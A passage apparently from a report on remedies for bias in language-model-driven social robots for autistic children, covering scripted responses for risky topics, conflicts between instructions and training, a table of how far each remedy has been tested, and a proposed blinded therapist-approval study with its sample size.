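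A designer can limit the conflict by scripting only the dangerous parts of a conversation. If Ben says he doesn't want to be alive, a reviewed response is probably better than one the model generates, and it can include calling a counsellor. The model can still write his revision plan. But something has to decide which kind of conversation this is, and "I can't do this any more" would still be ambiguous. Leah might benefit from reviewed wording on medication and self-harm, where a bad reply could do serious damage, but she needs freedom more than protection when she talks about presents.

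Other remedies conflict because they have different aims. A robot could easily be given both an instruction never to encourage masking and training that rewards it for keeping a child on task. When Leah changes the subject, the instruction would have the robot let her talk in her own way, while the training would have it redirect her. The designers, the family and, as far as possible, Leah have to decide what the robot is for, because no technical adjustment can resolve this conflict.

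### Tests with robots and real users

Very few of these remedies have reached the people they are meant to help.

| Remedy | Closest test | Robot present? | Intended users present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing disclosures | Models edited social media comments | No | No |
| Instructions | Models wrote answers and described pictures | No | No |
| Preference training | Models replied to simulated autistic children | No | No |
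| Approval by a therapist | Four experts ran sessions with NAO | Yes | No, a researcher played the child |
| Reviewed content | Autistic children used scripted robots | Yes | Yes, but without a comparison of bias |
| Co-design | Teenagers helped to design EMAR | Yes | Yes, but without a measure of bias |

Scripted robots have by far the longest record with autistic children. It shows that fixed content can work in structured therapy, but not how much bias the scripts avoided or how much conversation the children missed.

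Therapist approval could help researchers test the other remedies safely. A language model would write a robot's replies in real sessions, sometimes with the child's diagnosis in the prompt and sometimes without. The therapist would not know which, and would block anything unsuitable before the child heard it. Researchers would then compare how often the therapist blocked replies in each condition. If the true rates were 5% without the diagnosis and 10% with it, they would need about 430 replies per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 43 sessions at 20 replies each, or somewhat more because replies to the same child tend to be similar. An autistic adult should judge the same replies afterwards, in case the therapist approves clichés that an autistic person would have blocked.
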